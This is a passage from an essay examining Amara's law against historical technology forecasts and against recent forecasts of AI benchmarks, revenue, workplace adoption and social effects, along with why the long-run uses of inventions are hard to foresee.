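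| 5 | 5% | 12.5% | 5% | 3% |
| 10 | 18% | 25% | 22% | 4% |
| 15 | 50% | 37.5% | 99% | 6% |
| 20 | 82% | 50% | 443% | 8% |

A forecaster who extends the exponential growth is almost exactly right at year 5 but far too high at year 20, so the long-run error is the opposite of the one Amara's law describes. A forecaster who extends today's yearly increase is too low at every horizon. A straight line starting from zero gives Amara's pattern only if it has the right slope. If it rises five percentage points a year, for example, the forecast is too high until everyone has adopted the technology.

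An S-curve therefore makes Amara's law possible, but whether the law holds depends on how people forecast. Some well-known futurists have assumed that exponential growth would continue. The programmer Dan Luu reviewed the predictions of futurists listed on Wikipedia and found this to be one of their most common mistakes. In *Future Shock* (1970), Alvin Toffler gave the top speeds that people had reached, from 100 miles an hour in the 1880s to 800 by 1958 and 18,000 in orbit, and invited readers to imagine the rest. In 2001 the inventor Ray Kurzweil wrote that human lifespans were growing by almost half a year every year, and that within ten years they would be growing by more than a year every year. At that rate, a person's remaining life expectancy would never run out. Luu points out that American life expectancy was growing by only about 0.2 years a year at the time.

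Forecasters can predict a trend correctly and still draw the wrong conclusion from it. In 1998 Patrick Dixon, another futurist on the list, was roughly right that phone lines would become much cheaper. He concluded that people would have many lines at home by 2005, but they bought mobile phones instead.

### Friction first, accumulation later

The economist Shane Greenstein gives an economic explanation for Amara's law in the June 2026 Digitopoly column that described how dentists used VideaHealth's overlays. He argues that people overestimate the short run because they overlook friction. Engineers develop a product in a lab, where the problem is clear and everyone has the same goal. Outside the lab, the product runs into obstacles like those Evans describes in large companies, such as purchasing rules and departments with different priorities.

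Greenstein argues that people underestimate the long run because they overlook how improvements accumulate. Once some firms get past the friction, others copy them and build on the result. After 1995, hundreds of thousands of firms and users experimented with the internet at the same time. Nobody could have designed the commercial internet of 2025 in advance, because no single person or firm had the necessary knowledge.

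Digital music went through both phases. The MP3 format made songs small enough to send over a network, and the file-sharing service Napster showed that people wanted them. But record companies had not agreed to license the songs, and there was no workable way to pay. Revenues fell and lawsuits followed, so an observer could reasonably have thought enthusiasts had overestimated the technology's importance. Companies then pooled their patents on a newer format, AAC, which made it easier to license, and Apple used it for the iPod and iTunes. Over the next two decades, streaming services changed how people find music and pay for it.

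Greenstein argues that people overestimate technological change in the short run and underestimate it in the long run out of the same habit of focusing on the technology and not on the economy around it.

But Greenstein assumes that people eventually overcome the friction. He calls the result "not failure, just a delay", which is true of the MP3 but not of every technology. One of his own examples is Encarta, Microsoft's encyclopedia on disc. It sold well, but Microsoft discontinued it in 2009, when people could read Wikipedia for free. Anyone who had expected encyclopedias on disc to succeed would have been right for only a few years.

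### What happened to 100 "very likely" innovations?

Researchers have graded several large collections of old forecasts, which should be a better test than a few memorable stories. In 1967 Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener of the Hudson Institute, an American think tank, published a list of 100 technical innovations they considered very likely by the end of the century. Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, had a panel of eight reviewers judge the forecasts, and they rated fewer than half as good and timely. About 80% of the forecasts on computers and communications were right, but in every other field fewer than about 50% were.

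Kahn and Wiener made forecasts up to 33 years ahead, a span over which people expect too little, according to Amara's law. In most fields they expected too much. The economist John Kay (1998), in *The future is not what it used to be*, notes that we do not mine the oceans or live in undersea colonies. He thinks someone in 1966 who projected the past pace of change would have expected far too much in materials, transport, medicine and ways of life, and too little only in electronics.

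However, a list like this reveals overestimates much better than underestimates. Reviewers can mark a predicted undersea colony as a miss if it never appears, but they can't mark an important development that the forecasters never listed. A low hit rate shows that people expected too much of the things they named, but they may still have expected too little change overall.

### Early or late?

Forecasts of timing are a fairer test, because an event can arrive earlier or later than predicted. Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues (2013) found in *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* that forecasters were as likely to overestimate how long an event would take as to underestimate it. Their article grew out of a project for the US Department of Defense. The project first checked 310 forecasts and later extended the sample to 1,055, according to New Space Economy's *BryceTech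 Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026). Forecasts were more accurate when they covered shorter horizons or were based on numerical trends. Experts were best at predicting whether something would happen, while numerical methods were best at predicting when.

That result combines short and long horizons, so errors in opposite directions could have cancelled out. *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins, 2018) comes closer to testing Amara's law because it plots the direction of the error against the length of the forecast. Mullins, who had also worked on the Defense Department project, was able to check 435 forecasts from 16 documents, and analysed 423 after removing 12 extreme cases. The forecasts covered population, economics, energy and the environment as well as technology, and all looked at least ten years ahead.

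A forecast counted as right if its date was off by no more than 30% of the time between the forecast and the predicted date, so an event predicted in 1990 for 2000 could happen any time from 1997 to 2003. Forecasters were right 34% of the time at ten years, 33% at 11 to 20 years and 37% beyond that, compared with an estimated 21% for random guesses. A 30-year forecast could be wrong by nine years and still count, so the similar rates do not mean that distant forecasts were as precise.

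Mullins found that events did not tend to arrive earlier or later than predicted, and that this did not change as the forecast horizon lengthened. If people generally underestimated the long run, we would expect distant events to arrive early.

One group of forecasts fits Amara's law. The nineteen events in it, all predicted by a panel of experts, happened about six years early on average. But all the forecasts came from a single 1964 RAND report, and some of the events seem to have happened before it was published. The panel predicted, for example, that the military would have a lightweight rocket weapon for individual soldiers by 1984, although the bazooka dates from 1942.

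The timing errors also leave out predicted events that never happened. Of the 423 forecasts, 152 were right and another 84 came true outside the allowed period. The other 187 had not come true at all. Some of these may have predicted too little change, but many must have predicted too much. Including them would probably shift the record towards overestimation, even at horizons of ten years or more.

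### Science-fiction writers and professional futurists

Other collections show how much a hit rate depends on the grader. For *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine*, Holden Karnofsky commissioned a study of predictions in the non-fiction of Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. He chose them because they are famous for their stories rather than for accurate predictions. The research firm Arb searched 475 files, about a third of the three writers' non-fiction, and scored each prediction as correct, incorrect or ambiguous.

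Karnofsky counted only predictions that looked at least 30 years ahead and left out the ambiguous ones. By that count, Asimov got 23 right and 29 wrong, a success rate of 44%. Counting his 14 ambiguous predictions as misses would lower the rate to 35%. In 1964 Asimov correctly predicted that only unmanned ships would have landed on Mars by 2014, but he also predicted that vehicles would travel a foot or two above the ground. Most of the predictions in the study had no clear date, and Arb usually assigned these the author's average horizon, so we cannot tell from them whether the writers expected things too early or too late.

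In 1999, Kurzweil made predictions about both 2009 and 2019, which volunteers later graded. Karnofsky reports that about as many of the ten-year predictions were true as false. Among the 20-year predictions, false ones outnumbered true ones by almost three to one. Karnofsky considers Kurzweil "too aggressive overall", so the results suggest that Kurzweil overestimated change more over 20 years than over ten, the opposite of what Amara's law would predict.

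Kurzweil has claimed that 86% of his predictions were accurate. Luu checked a list that a supporter had cited as evidence for this and found that only four of the 59 predictions, or 7%, were correct. He also found that only three of Kurzweil's 105 predictions about 2019 had an average grade that rounded to "true". Luu grades strictly and thinks Karnofsky is too lenient, because near misses should count as misses and a statement that something "may well" happen cannot be wrong. Karnofsky is lenient because a forecaster can be overconfident and still have useful ideas, but this makes the hit rate harder to interpret.

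Forecasters who grade themselves tend to do well. Andy Hines, a futurist who had found that he and his colleagues were about 67% accurate, found rereading Albright's study sobering. Luu says futurists often make hundreds of predictions and later mention only the ones that came true.

Transport forecasts have an especially poor record. HSE University's *HSE Experts Reveal Low Accuracy of Technology Forecasts in Transportation* describes a 2026 study of Japanese surveys in which experts gave forecasts, saw a summary of one another's answers and then answered again. Accuracy fell from 26.4% to 23.4% in the second round, which was supposed to improve the forecasts. Forecasts about aviation and railways were the least accurate.

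| Graded by | Forecasts | Judged right |
|---|---|---|
| Albright | 100 innovations, up to 33 years ahead | Under 50% |
| Mullins | 423 on many subjects, at least 10 years ahead | 36% |
| Karnofsky, using Arb's scores | Asimov, Clarke and Heinlein, at least 30 years ahead | 44%, 47% and 32% |
| Luu | Kurzweil, Michio Kaku and Dixon, various horizons | 7%, 3% and 10% |
| HSE University | 647 observations on 167 transport topics | About 25% |

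The percentages are not comparable, because some predictions were much harder than others. None of these studies measures the direction of error at both short and long horizons, as a test of Amara's law would require. Mullins measures the direction, but only at horizons of ten years or more.

Most of the technology forecasts in these studies are also about whether someone will build a device, while Amara's law is about a technology's effects. *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940* (Wise, 1976) separated the two in predictions that Americans made during that period. Fewer than half of the predictions had come true or were on the way to doing so, and predictions of effects were significantly less accurate than predictions of technical change. Technical expertise helped only slightly, if at all. A forecaster who is good at predicting devices may therefore still be poor at predicting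 their effects.

### The internet, solar panels and Concorde

Defenders of Amara's law often cite the economist Paul Krugman, who wrote in 1998 that by about 2005 it would be clear that the internet had affected the economy no more than the fax machine had. Ridley presents this as the kind of remark people make after the first excitement has faded, but the dotcom boom was still growing in 1998. Krugman was also looking only seven years ahead, a period over which he should have expected too much by Ridley's own version of the maxim. His forecast fits Licklider's version better, since there seven years is long enough for people to expect too little.

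Krugman's remark also doesn't fit Greenstein's explanation well. Krugman, who later won a Nobel prize in economics, was thinking about the economy, not marveling at a prototype as an engineer might, and he still greatly underestimated the internet. He was less wrong than people remember, since the productivity surge that computers helped cause ended in 2004, but the fax machine isn't credited with even a temporary surge.

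In *A brief history of the future of manufacturing*, Youtie, Shapira and colleagues (2007) found that American forecasters in the 1980s expected too much of technologies for integrating factory systems, and that manufacturers in the 1990s adopted the internet much faster than forecasters had expected.

Solar power is a clearer exception to the first half of Amara's law, because forecasters underestimated it in the short run too. During the 2010s, the International Energy Agency's main scenarios repeatedly showed annual solar installations levelling off, while actual installations kept rising. The agency described these as scenarios based on existing and announced policies, not as forecasts, but anyone who used them to plan for the next five years would have expected too little solar power. The forecaster in the table who extends today's yearly increase makes a similar error, because such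 a forecast falls behind as soon as growth speeds up.

Mobile phones may be a similar case. In *The manifold problems of technology forecasting*, the mathematician Andrew Odlyzko agrees that technology forecasts are generally far too optimistic, but points out that the success of wireless telephony surprised even some of its inventors and promoters.

Supersonic passenger travel was a disappointment in both the short and the long run. Many airlines took options on Concorde in the 1960s, but only British Airways and Air France bought it. It began carrying passengers in 1976 and stopped in 2003 without a successor. GWI's *Prediction vs reality* uses Concorde to show that a technology can work without enough people wanting to buy it. The aircraft was loud and expensive to run, and airlines solved neither problem. Someone who discounted the early enthusiasm but relied on Amara's law to predict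 a supersonic boom by 2000 would have been wrong.

### Why the successes mislead

People usually illustrate Amara's law with electricity, the internet or the railway, chosen because they became important. Choosing examples this way almost guarantees that early forecasts will look too low, because it leaves out predictions that never came true, such as undersea colonies.

Suppose inventors introduce 100 technologies, and nobody can tell which will succeed. Ten of them follow the S-curve above, reaching 5% of people in year 5 and 82% in year 20. The other 90 never attract any users. A forecaster predicts that each of the 100 will reach 10% of people in year 5 and still be at 10% in year 20.

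| | Forecast | Average of the ten successes | Average of all 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year 5 | 10% | 5% | 0.5% |
| Year 20 | 10% | 82% | 8.2% |

A historian who studies only the ten successes will find that the forecaster overestimated the short run by a factor of two and greatly underestimated the long run, as Amara's law says. Across all 100, the forecaster overestimated both, so the law appears only because the historian left out the failures.

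Ridley uses the steam engine as an example of early hype, then disappointment, then success. In 1791 the poet and physician Erasmus Darwin predicted that steam would soon drive barges, fast cars and a "flying-chariot". By 1814 most people thought the steam locomotive was impractical, and then George Stephenson's engines proved them wrong. Ridley's description fits rail travel, but steam never became a practical way to fly, so Darwin's prediction about flying was too optimistic even in the long run.

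Graded lists of predictions have the opposite bias. They include the failures but omit whatever nobody predicted. A fair test would start with all the technologies that people were discussing in, say, 1990, whatever happened to them later. It would then check whether forecasts of how many people would use each one after five, ten and 20 years were too high or too low.

This bias matters whenever someone uses Amara's law to argue that a disappointing technology will eventually transform the economy. Most technologies that did so started slowly, as electricity did in factories, but so did many that came to nothing. Early disappointment is therefore poor evidence of later success. For AI, the case for large long-run effects has to rest on what the models can do and how people are learning to use them.

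## Which forecasts about AI turned out too high, and which too low?

Forecasts about AI are easier to grade than most older forecasts because, since 2021, researchers have asked thousands of people for numbers and dates. Most forecasters underestimated AI's capabilities, which is the opposite of the short-run overestimation described by Amara's law. They also expected AI companies to earn much less than they did. The forecasts that were too high were mostly about work, politics and public opinion. Forecasts of little change in total output or employment have been right so far, but they were the easiest to make.

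### Test scores

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute gathered 169 superforecasters and subject experts for a tournament on threats to humanity. *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reviews the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions that had answers by September 2025. Three of the AI questions were about benchmarks: MATH (competition problems), MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) and QuALITY (understanding long texts). Another asked when AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025.

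| What happened | Probability experts gave it | Probability superforecasters gave it |
|---|---|---|
| The MATH score | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| The MMLU score | 25% | 7.2% |
| The QuALITY score | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

An event that a forecaster considers 9% likely should still happen about one time in eleven, so a single miss proves little. If the four outcomes had been independent, the superforecasters' figures would put the chance of all four at about one in 32,000. But better models raise every score at once, so the four misses were closer to one large surprise than to four separate ones, and the same figures are compatible with a chance of up to 2.3% for all four.

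Sarma and colleagues describe earlier contests, organised by the AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt from 2021 to 2023, in which experts and superforecasters both underestimated progress on benchmarks such as MATH. By the second year the machine-learning researchers had adjusted their forecasts, but the superforecasters' were still too low.

The people in the 2022 tournament were too optimistic about two climate technologies. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 to $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, but it cost $7.50. The median expert expected machines to capture 0.6 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year from the air, and the median superforecaster expected 0.32 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million. Those outcomes depended on companies building plants, whereas a benchmark score can rise as soon as one laboratory has a better model. Two technologies are too few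 to establish a rule, but the contrast with AI benchmarks is what one would expect if capability can move faster than adoption.

Since June 2025 the institute has also run the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, or LEAP, which surveys the same people every month. Its 339 experts include computer scientists, economists, policy specialists and staff at AI companies (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, 2025). Superforecasters and members of the public answer the same questions. The institute offers prizes for accuracy, and the experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each of the first surveys.

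In late 2025 LEAP asked about the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark. The median expert expected the best model to solve 14% of them in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had already reached 33% when *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* reported these forecasts. A reader commented that the set contained only 15 problems, so 33% meant five. A model able to solve 14% of such problems would get five or more right about 5% of the time, and that chance rises when many models take the test and only the best score counts. Luck is still an unlikely explanation, because Benjamin Todd's *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026) puts the best score at the end of 2025 at 53%.

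LEAP's forecasts for FrontierMath, a benchmark of problems that might take a doctoral student in mathematics several days, were too low. When the best score was 19%, the median expert expected a score of 75% by the end of 2030. Todd reports that models reached 94% in September 2026, more than four years before that date.

The panel did only a little better when it had fresher information. The AI evaluator METR rates models by the length of software task they can complete, measured by how long a skilled person would need. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert in April and May expected the best model to complete 3.4-hour tasks with 80% success by the end of the year, up from 1.5 hours at the start of the survey. Before the survey closed, METR had already measured 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's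 Mythos model.

Benchmarks probably make forecasters look more pessimistic than they are. Researchers design benchmarks around tasks that models do badly but might soon do well, and survey organisers choose benchmarks that people are watching. If models had scored zero on a test for five years, few organisers would ask about it, so correct low forecasts for such tests would rarely be recorded.

### A Millennium Prize problem by 2030

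An unsolved problem is a better test in this respect because nobody designed it with AI in mind. LEAP's second survey, in 2025, included a question on whether AI would solve or substantially help solve a Millennium Prize problem. The median expert gave this a 10% chance by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. A quarter of the experts put the chance by 2030 at 50% or more, and another quarter at 10% or less.

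One sceptical mathematician on the panel wrote that AI could apply known techniques to get new results, but only results that leading mathematicians would find very easy. Other sceptics said that Olympiad medals were irrelevant because an Olympiad problem takes a gifted teenager an afternoon, while a Millennium problem can take a whole career. Several thought AI would need an entirely new design. Optimists pointed out that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had said in January 2025 that his company was close to solving a Millennium problem and might do so within a year or 18 months.

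OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem in September 2026. On 20 November, Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster announced a stronger result on the same problem (Kai Williams, 2026, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*). Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis the same day. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and is probably longer than all the Lean code people had written before. Independent mathematicians ran it through several proof-checkers the next day and found every step valid. According to MoveTheNeedle.news, Alpöge says he guided the search and credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument.

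Other groups of experts had been even further off. When more than 1,000 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences answered a similar question in December 2024, their median date for AI solving an unsolved problem of this kind was about 2054, 28 years too late.

LEAP's question is technically still open. The Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts* explains that a problem counts as solved only when the Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers the prizes, says so. Before it does, someone must publish the solution in a suitable outlet, at least two years must pass, and mathematicians must generally accept it. For Navier–Stokes, that means September 2028 at the earliest. Alpöge released code instead of a traditional paper, so the two-year wait for the Riemann hypothesis may not have begun. The institute took seven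 years after publication to recognize the only earlier solution, to the Poincaré conjecture.

These conditions make the 10% forecast for 2027 look too high, if anything. Dan Mayland, the superforecaster whom the institute interviewed, read the rules and gave 2% for 2027. He gave 40% for 2030, twice the median, partly because of Hassabis's remark. Some panellists may have believed that AI would find a proof by 2030 but doubted that the Clay Institute would approve it in time. For them, 20% would understate what they expected of AI. But the sceptics' written reasons suggest that many didn't think AI could find a proof.

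Forecasters often grade a probability with the Brier score, the square of the gap between the forecast and what happened, counting 1 for yes and 0 for no:

Brier score = (forecast − outcome)²

If the Clay Institute accepts one of the solutions by 2030, the median expert will score (0.2 − 1)² = 0.64 and Mayland 0.36, where zero is perfect and always answering 50% scores 0.25. A 20% forecast is not absurd just because the event happened, but AI solved two of these problems within about a year of the panel's forecast, so 20% is hard to defend as a judgement about capability.

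### Who came closest?

Todd compared how accurate several groups' forecasts had been over the previous 18 months, using benchmarks, METR's task lengths, company revenue and the use of AI at work. By his account, superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most, and AI experts underestimated it less. Only the leaders of AI companies tended to be slightly too optimistic. Things they said would happen in six months usually took between six and 18 months.

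Todd is also assessing his own forecasts. In March 2025 he argued that artificial general intelligence might well arrive by 2030, and critics accused him of believing company hype. He later joined LEAP, and two of his five formal forecasts were much too low, falling outside the ranges he had given. He gave AI a 7% chance of solving a major open problem in mathematics by the end of 2027.

He offers two explanations that probably apply to other people too. AI had begun to improve faster in 2024, and in early 2025 he couldn't tell whether this would last, so he guessed roughly halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also misread the early part of the curve, where it is easy to mistake doubling for a small, steady gain. If a score rises from 2% to 4% and keeps doubling every six months, it will reach 64% after another two years, while a forecaster who adds two points every six months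 will expect 12%.

Hassabis's forecast fits Todd's rule about company leaders quite well. The year and a half he gave would have ended in July 2026, and the Navier–Stokes proof came two months later, although from a rival company. Several panellists had dismissed such statements because the people making them had something to sell. Their suspicion was reasonable, but company leaders also see models that nobody outside has used, so their forecasts contain information about capability.

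They have less inside knowledge of how other organisations will use AI, and this may be why they overshot. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), a website that tracks prominent predictions, had settled five of its 11 by September. The one success was the Olympiad gold medal. Elon Musk's forecast that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025 failed, and so did three predictions about work:

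- Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the field, thought AI would make radiologists obsolete.
- Dario Amodei of Anthropic expected AI to write 90% of code by 2025.
- Sam Altman of OpenAI expected AI agents to join the workforce in 2025.

The website selects the most prominent predictions, so its 20% success rate is weak evidence of how forecasters do in general. Some of the failures were near misses. Claude was writing more than 80% of Anthropic's new code by May 2026, so Amodei was wrong about the date but close to right about his own company.

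One group of outsiders forecast AI capabilities well. At the start of 2025, the AI Digest, a website that explains AI developments, invited readers to predict the year's progress. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* scores the 421 people who took part. Most were early in their careers, and half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030.

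| Benchmark | What it tests | Score when the survey opened | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | AI research problems (1 = human expert) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing real software faults | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | Professional security contests | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld | Simple tasks on a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
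| FrontierMath | Very hard mathematics | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

The survey participants' forecasts were almost exactly right on two benchmarks, too low on two and somewhat too high on one. OpenAI announced its o3 model around the time of the survey, which helped the participants because the model raised the best FrontierMath score from 2% to 24%. Somewhat surprisingly, those who expected human-level machines after 2030 did as well as those who expected them sooner, so people can evidently predict next year's scores well without being right about what the scores will lead to.

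The results of the 2022 tournament also support this. The institute found no relationship between forecasters' accuracy on the first 38 questions and their estimates of the long-term risks.

### A scenario graded by two of its writers

*AI 2027* is a harder case, since it described a whole sequence of events and moved faster than almost anyone else expected. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, checked its claims about 2025 in February. They gave each numerical prediction a "pace of progress" multiplier. A multiplier of 1 means that reality kept up with the scenario, and 0.5 means that it moved half as fast. In effect:

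pace = time the scenario allowed for a change ÷ time the change took

OpenAI was valued at $300 billion when *AI 2027* came out in April 2025. In the scenario, the leading company reached $500 billion two months later, in June. OpenAI reached that valuation in October, after six months, so its pace was about a third of the one predicted.

Lifland and Kokotajlo combined the multipliers by category so that a cluster of similar predictions would not dominate the result. This gave 58 to 66%, depending on the kind of average, and they settled on roughly 65%. In July 2026 they added that the figure was closer to 75% in a preliminary analysis of newer data. Todd cites 70 to 90% from another of the group's updates.

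The multiplier also gives new dates for the rest of the scenario. AI was predicted to go from fully automating programming to superintelligence during 2027, 21 to 33 months after publication. At 65% of the predicted pace, this period would fall 32 to 51 months after publication, from late 2027 to mid-2029. At 75%, it would run from about August 2027 to the end of 2028. Lifland and Kokotajlo think the true dates are later, because they expect growth in computing power and research staff to slow. With that correction, the 65% pace gave mid-2028 to mid-2030.

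All this assumes that the speed of the early, measurable steps indicates the speed of the later ones. The grading covers benchmarks, revenue and computing power in 2025. It can't show whether AI that automates programming would become superintelligent within a year, which is the most disputed part of the scenario.

The grade also depends on Lifland and Kokotajlo's own choices, and an outside grader could have reached a noticeably different number from the same facts. Averaging the individual predictions instead of the categories raises the pace from 65% to 75% (the mean) or 84% (the median). On METR's task lengths, AI progressed at 1.04 times the pace of a central run of their forecasting model, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the curve they originally published, which contained an error. Progress in how much AI speeds up research came out behind schedule mainly because they had lowered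 their own estimate of where it stood at the start. They disclose all of this and publish their spreadsheet, and the 65% result does not flatter their forecast.

*AI 2027* described the single path its writers considered most likely, so it was not a forecast in the usual sense. Their median dates were later than those in the scenario. In early 2026, Kokotajlo's median for the full automation of programming was 2029, and Lifland's was in the early 2030s.

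### Revenue and use at work

Many people who expected AI to improve quickly still thought companies would be slow to pay for it. The AI Digest's respondents forecast benchmarks accurately but were off by almost half on revenue. The figures below are *annualised*, meaning they show what a company would earn in a year at its current rate.

| What people forecast | Forecast | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, end of 2025 (AI Digest survey) | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
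| OpenAI, 2025 (*AI 2027*) | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Largest AI company, September 2026 (*AI 2027*) | $38 billion | About $65 billion |
| OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $90 billion | $100 billion by July |

Old data caused part of the first error. The survey listed the three companies' combined revenue as $4.7 billion, but that figure used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024, and the true total at the end of that year was about $6.4 billion. Many respondents expected revenue to double or triple. Tripling the correct figure would have given a forecast of $19.2 billion, which removes less than a quarter of the error. The rest arose because revenue grew by a factor of 4.8.

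How accurate a forecast looks can depend heavily on when it is graded. In 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner's essay series *Situational Awareness* sketched AI revenue of about $100 billion a year. *Situational awareness a two year scorecard* judged revenue to be meaningfully behind schedule in spring 2026, when the most generous count was about $60 billion. By July, OpenAI and Anthropic alone had reached $100 billion, according to Todd's figures. The two counts may not cover the same products, but within a few months it was much less clear that the forecast had been too high.

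Revenue is better evidence of adoption than of effects. Use at work is a more direct measure of adoption, and forecasts of it were too low by a smaller margin. Todd says most forecasters expected AI to assist with 4% of work by the end of 2025, and the actual share was 5.7%. This error may be partly due to the starting figure. When LEAP asked about working hours, it told panellists that the share in 2024 was 2%, so a forecast of 4% meant they expected the share to double. Economists later revised the 2024 estimate to between 1.6% and 6.6%, with a midpoint of 4.1%. If the midpoint is right, the forecast was low mostly because the starting figure was low, and AI use at work grew by about 40% in a year, rather than nearly tripling as the 2% figure implies.

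The accuracy of predictions about AI agents depended on who was expected to use them. *AI 2027* predicted that in mid-2025 companies would advertise agents as personal assistants but struggle to find many users for them, while specialised coding agents would begin to change programming. Lifland and Kokotajlo count both predictions as correct. Altman's broader claim that agents would join the workforce in 2025 was too high, although nobody had defined how many agents, or what kind of work, would count as joining it.

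### Jobs, growth and politics

Very few forecasts of AI's effects can be checked yet. Todd notes that he and most other forecasters expected no large change in GDP or employment by now, and there has been none. They deserve only modest credit for this, because national output and employment rarely move far from their trends in 18 months, and someone who knew nothing about AI would have made the same prediction. In the 2022 tournament, the typical individual forecaster was no more accurate than either a rule that always predicts no change or one that extends the current trend.

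Most of the dramatic predictions have deadlines that are still years away. In May 2025 Amodei said AI could raise unemployment to between 10 and 20% within one to five years. With American unemployment below 5%, the early end of that timeline looks wrong, but the final deadline is May 2030. LEAP's median expert expects the number of white-collar jobs to grow by 2% between January 2025 and December 2030, compared with 6.8% if the recent trend continued. The eventual figure won't show how much of any shortfall AI caused.

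Respondents to an AI Digest survey tended to overestimate public concern about technology. The survey asked what share of Americans would name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem at the end of 2025. The median forecast was 2%, but the actual share was about 0.6%. Some respondents expected concern to surge because of job losses and safety fears. The share was about 0.4% when they made their forecasts, so predicting no change would have been much more accurate.

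In *Forecasting alpha is running out*, a short essay from 1 December, Nardo (2026) argues that this is a general pattern. People with excellent records on AI earned them by predicting technical progress, and they have done much worse on politics, geopolitics and culture. Nardo's main example is Kokotajlo's 2021 essay about 2026. Kokotajlo correctly predicted that chatbots would give way to models that write notes to themselves as they reason, and then to agents. He also came close on the size of the largest training run in 2024. But he expected a great surge of AI propaganda and an internet split into separate ideological zones, such as one for a Christian coalition. He has since said that he was probably just wrong about AI changing people's political views.

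*AI 2027* was similarly wrong to predict that China would bring its AI laboratories and computing power under central control by mid-2026. Companies such as DeepSeek and Moonshot still compete with one another.

Nardo's explanation is that AI capability has followed fairly straight lines on a logarithmic graph, and the successful forecasters extended those lines even when the result sounded like science fiction. Forecasters have no similar trend to extend when predicting whether the United States and China will negotiate over AI, or whom voters will blame if they lose their jobs.

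This is plausible, but the evidence comes largely from Kokotajlo's essay and a scenario he helped write. Vague social predictions are also hard to grade. Kokotajlo thinks the propaganda did increase, though less than he had feared, but his essay gave no number, so nobody can say how far off he was. The survey question about public concern had both a number and a past trend, and forecasters still got it wrong because they ignored the trend. Some of their trouble predicting society may therefore come from a preference for dramatic stories, which they could correct.

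Nardo's pattern also holds only for the forecasters who extrapolated trends. They predicted capability well and politics badly. LEAP's broader panel of experts did badly on capability, and its record on society isn't known yet because most of its questions about jobs and daily life run to 2030 or 2040. The experts have changed their views only slightly since their early misses. Their average rating of how much AI will matter by 2040 rose from 7.86 in mid-2025 to 8.06 in spring 2026, on a ten-point scale where 8 means a technology as important as electricity.

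## Why are the long-run effects of a technology so hard to foresee?

LEAP's experts expect AI to matter about as much as electricity by 2040. Someone could correctly forecast that without being able to name any new use people will have found for AI by then. Earlier observers also struggled to foresee the uses of steam engines, radios and lasers, even when they could see the machines working.

In *Uncertainty and Technological Change* (1996), the economic historian Nathan Rosenberg notes that most attempts at innovation fail, but he is more interested in the successes. Even after engineers had shown that these inventions worked, almost nobody foresaw what effects they would have.

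### Why a working machine reveals so little

Most inventions start out crude. ENIAC, the first electronic digital computer, contained 18,000 vacuum tubes, was more than 100 feet long and was very unreliable. Before 1950 the usual view was that a few computers would meet the whole world's needs, and Thomas Watson Sr., the president of IBM, did not believe there would be a large market. Rosenberg thinks Watson may have been roughly right about machines like ENIAC, but Watson failed to foresee how small, cheap and reliable computers would become. A committee of the US National Academy of Sciences made the same mistake in 1940, when it dismissed the gas turbine as an aircraft engine because it expected one to weigh 15 pounds per horsepower, compared with just over one for piston engines. Within a year the British were running a turbine that weighed 0.4 pounds per horsepower.

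People also find many uses for an invention only after they have it. British inventors built the steam engine to pump water out of flooded mines, and for a long time people thought of it only as a pump. Later it drove textile mills, ships and trains, and for a while it generated electricity. Doctors first prescribed beta blockers for two heart conditions, and by 1996 for more than 20 conditions, including alcoholism.

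Some uses of a technology depend on another invention that does not exist yet. According to Charles Townes, who won a Nobel prize for research on the laser, Bell Labs' patent lawyers at first refused to patent the laser because light had never mattered to the telephone business. To see its value, they would have had to foresee glass fibres that could carry light over long distances, which the fibres of the early 1960s could not do. In 1966 the best transatlantic telephone cable carried 138 conversations at once, and the first fibre-optic one, laid in 1988, carried 40,000.

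Even people who like a new technology tend to see it as an improvement to an old one. In the 1830s and 1840s, supporters of railways thought of them as feeders for the canals, useful where the land was too hilly to dig. Alexander Graham Bell called his telephone patent "Improvements in Telegraphy". Guglielmo Marconi expected radio to serve ships and navies that could not use wires. When someone first proposed public broadcasting, a future leader of the industry could think of only one regular use for it, Sunday sermons, because only preachers regularly spoke to a mass audience. Companies will be starting with AI in much the same way if, as Evans expects, they buy it as a better version of the software they already rent.

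These surprises add up over time. Suppose there is a 5% chance each year that someone finds a use that changes what a technology is mainly for. The figure is invented, but the arithmetic applies to any constant yearly chance:

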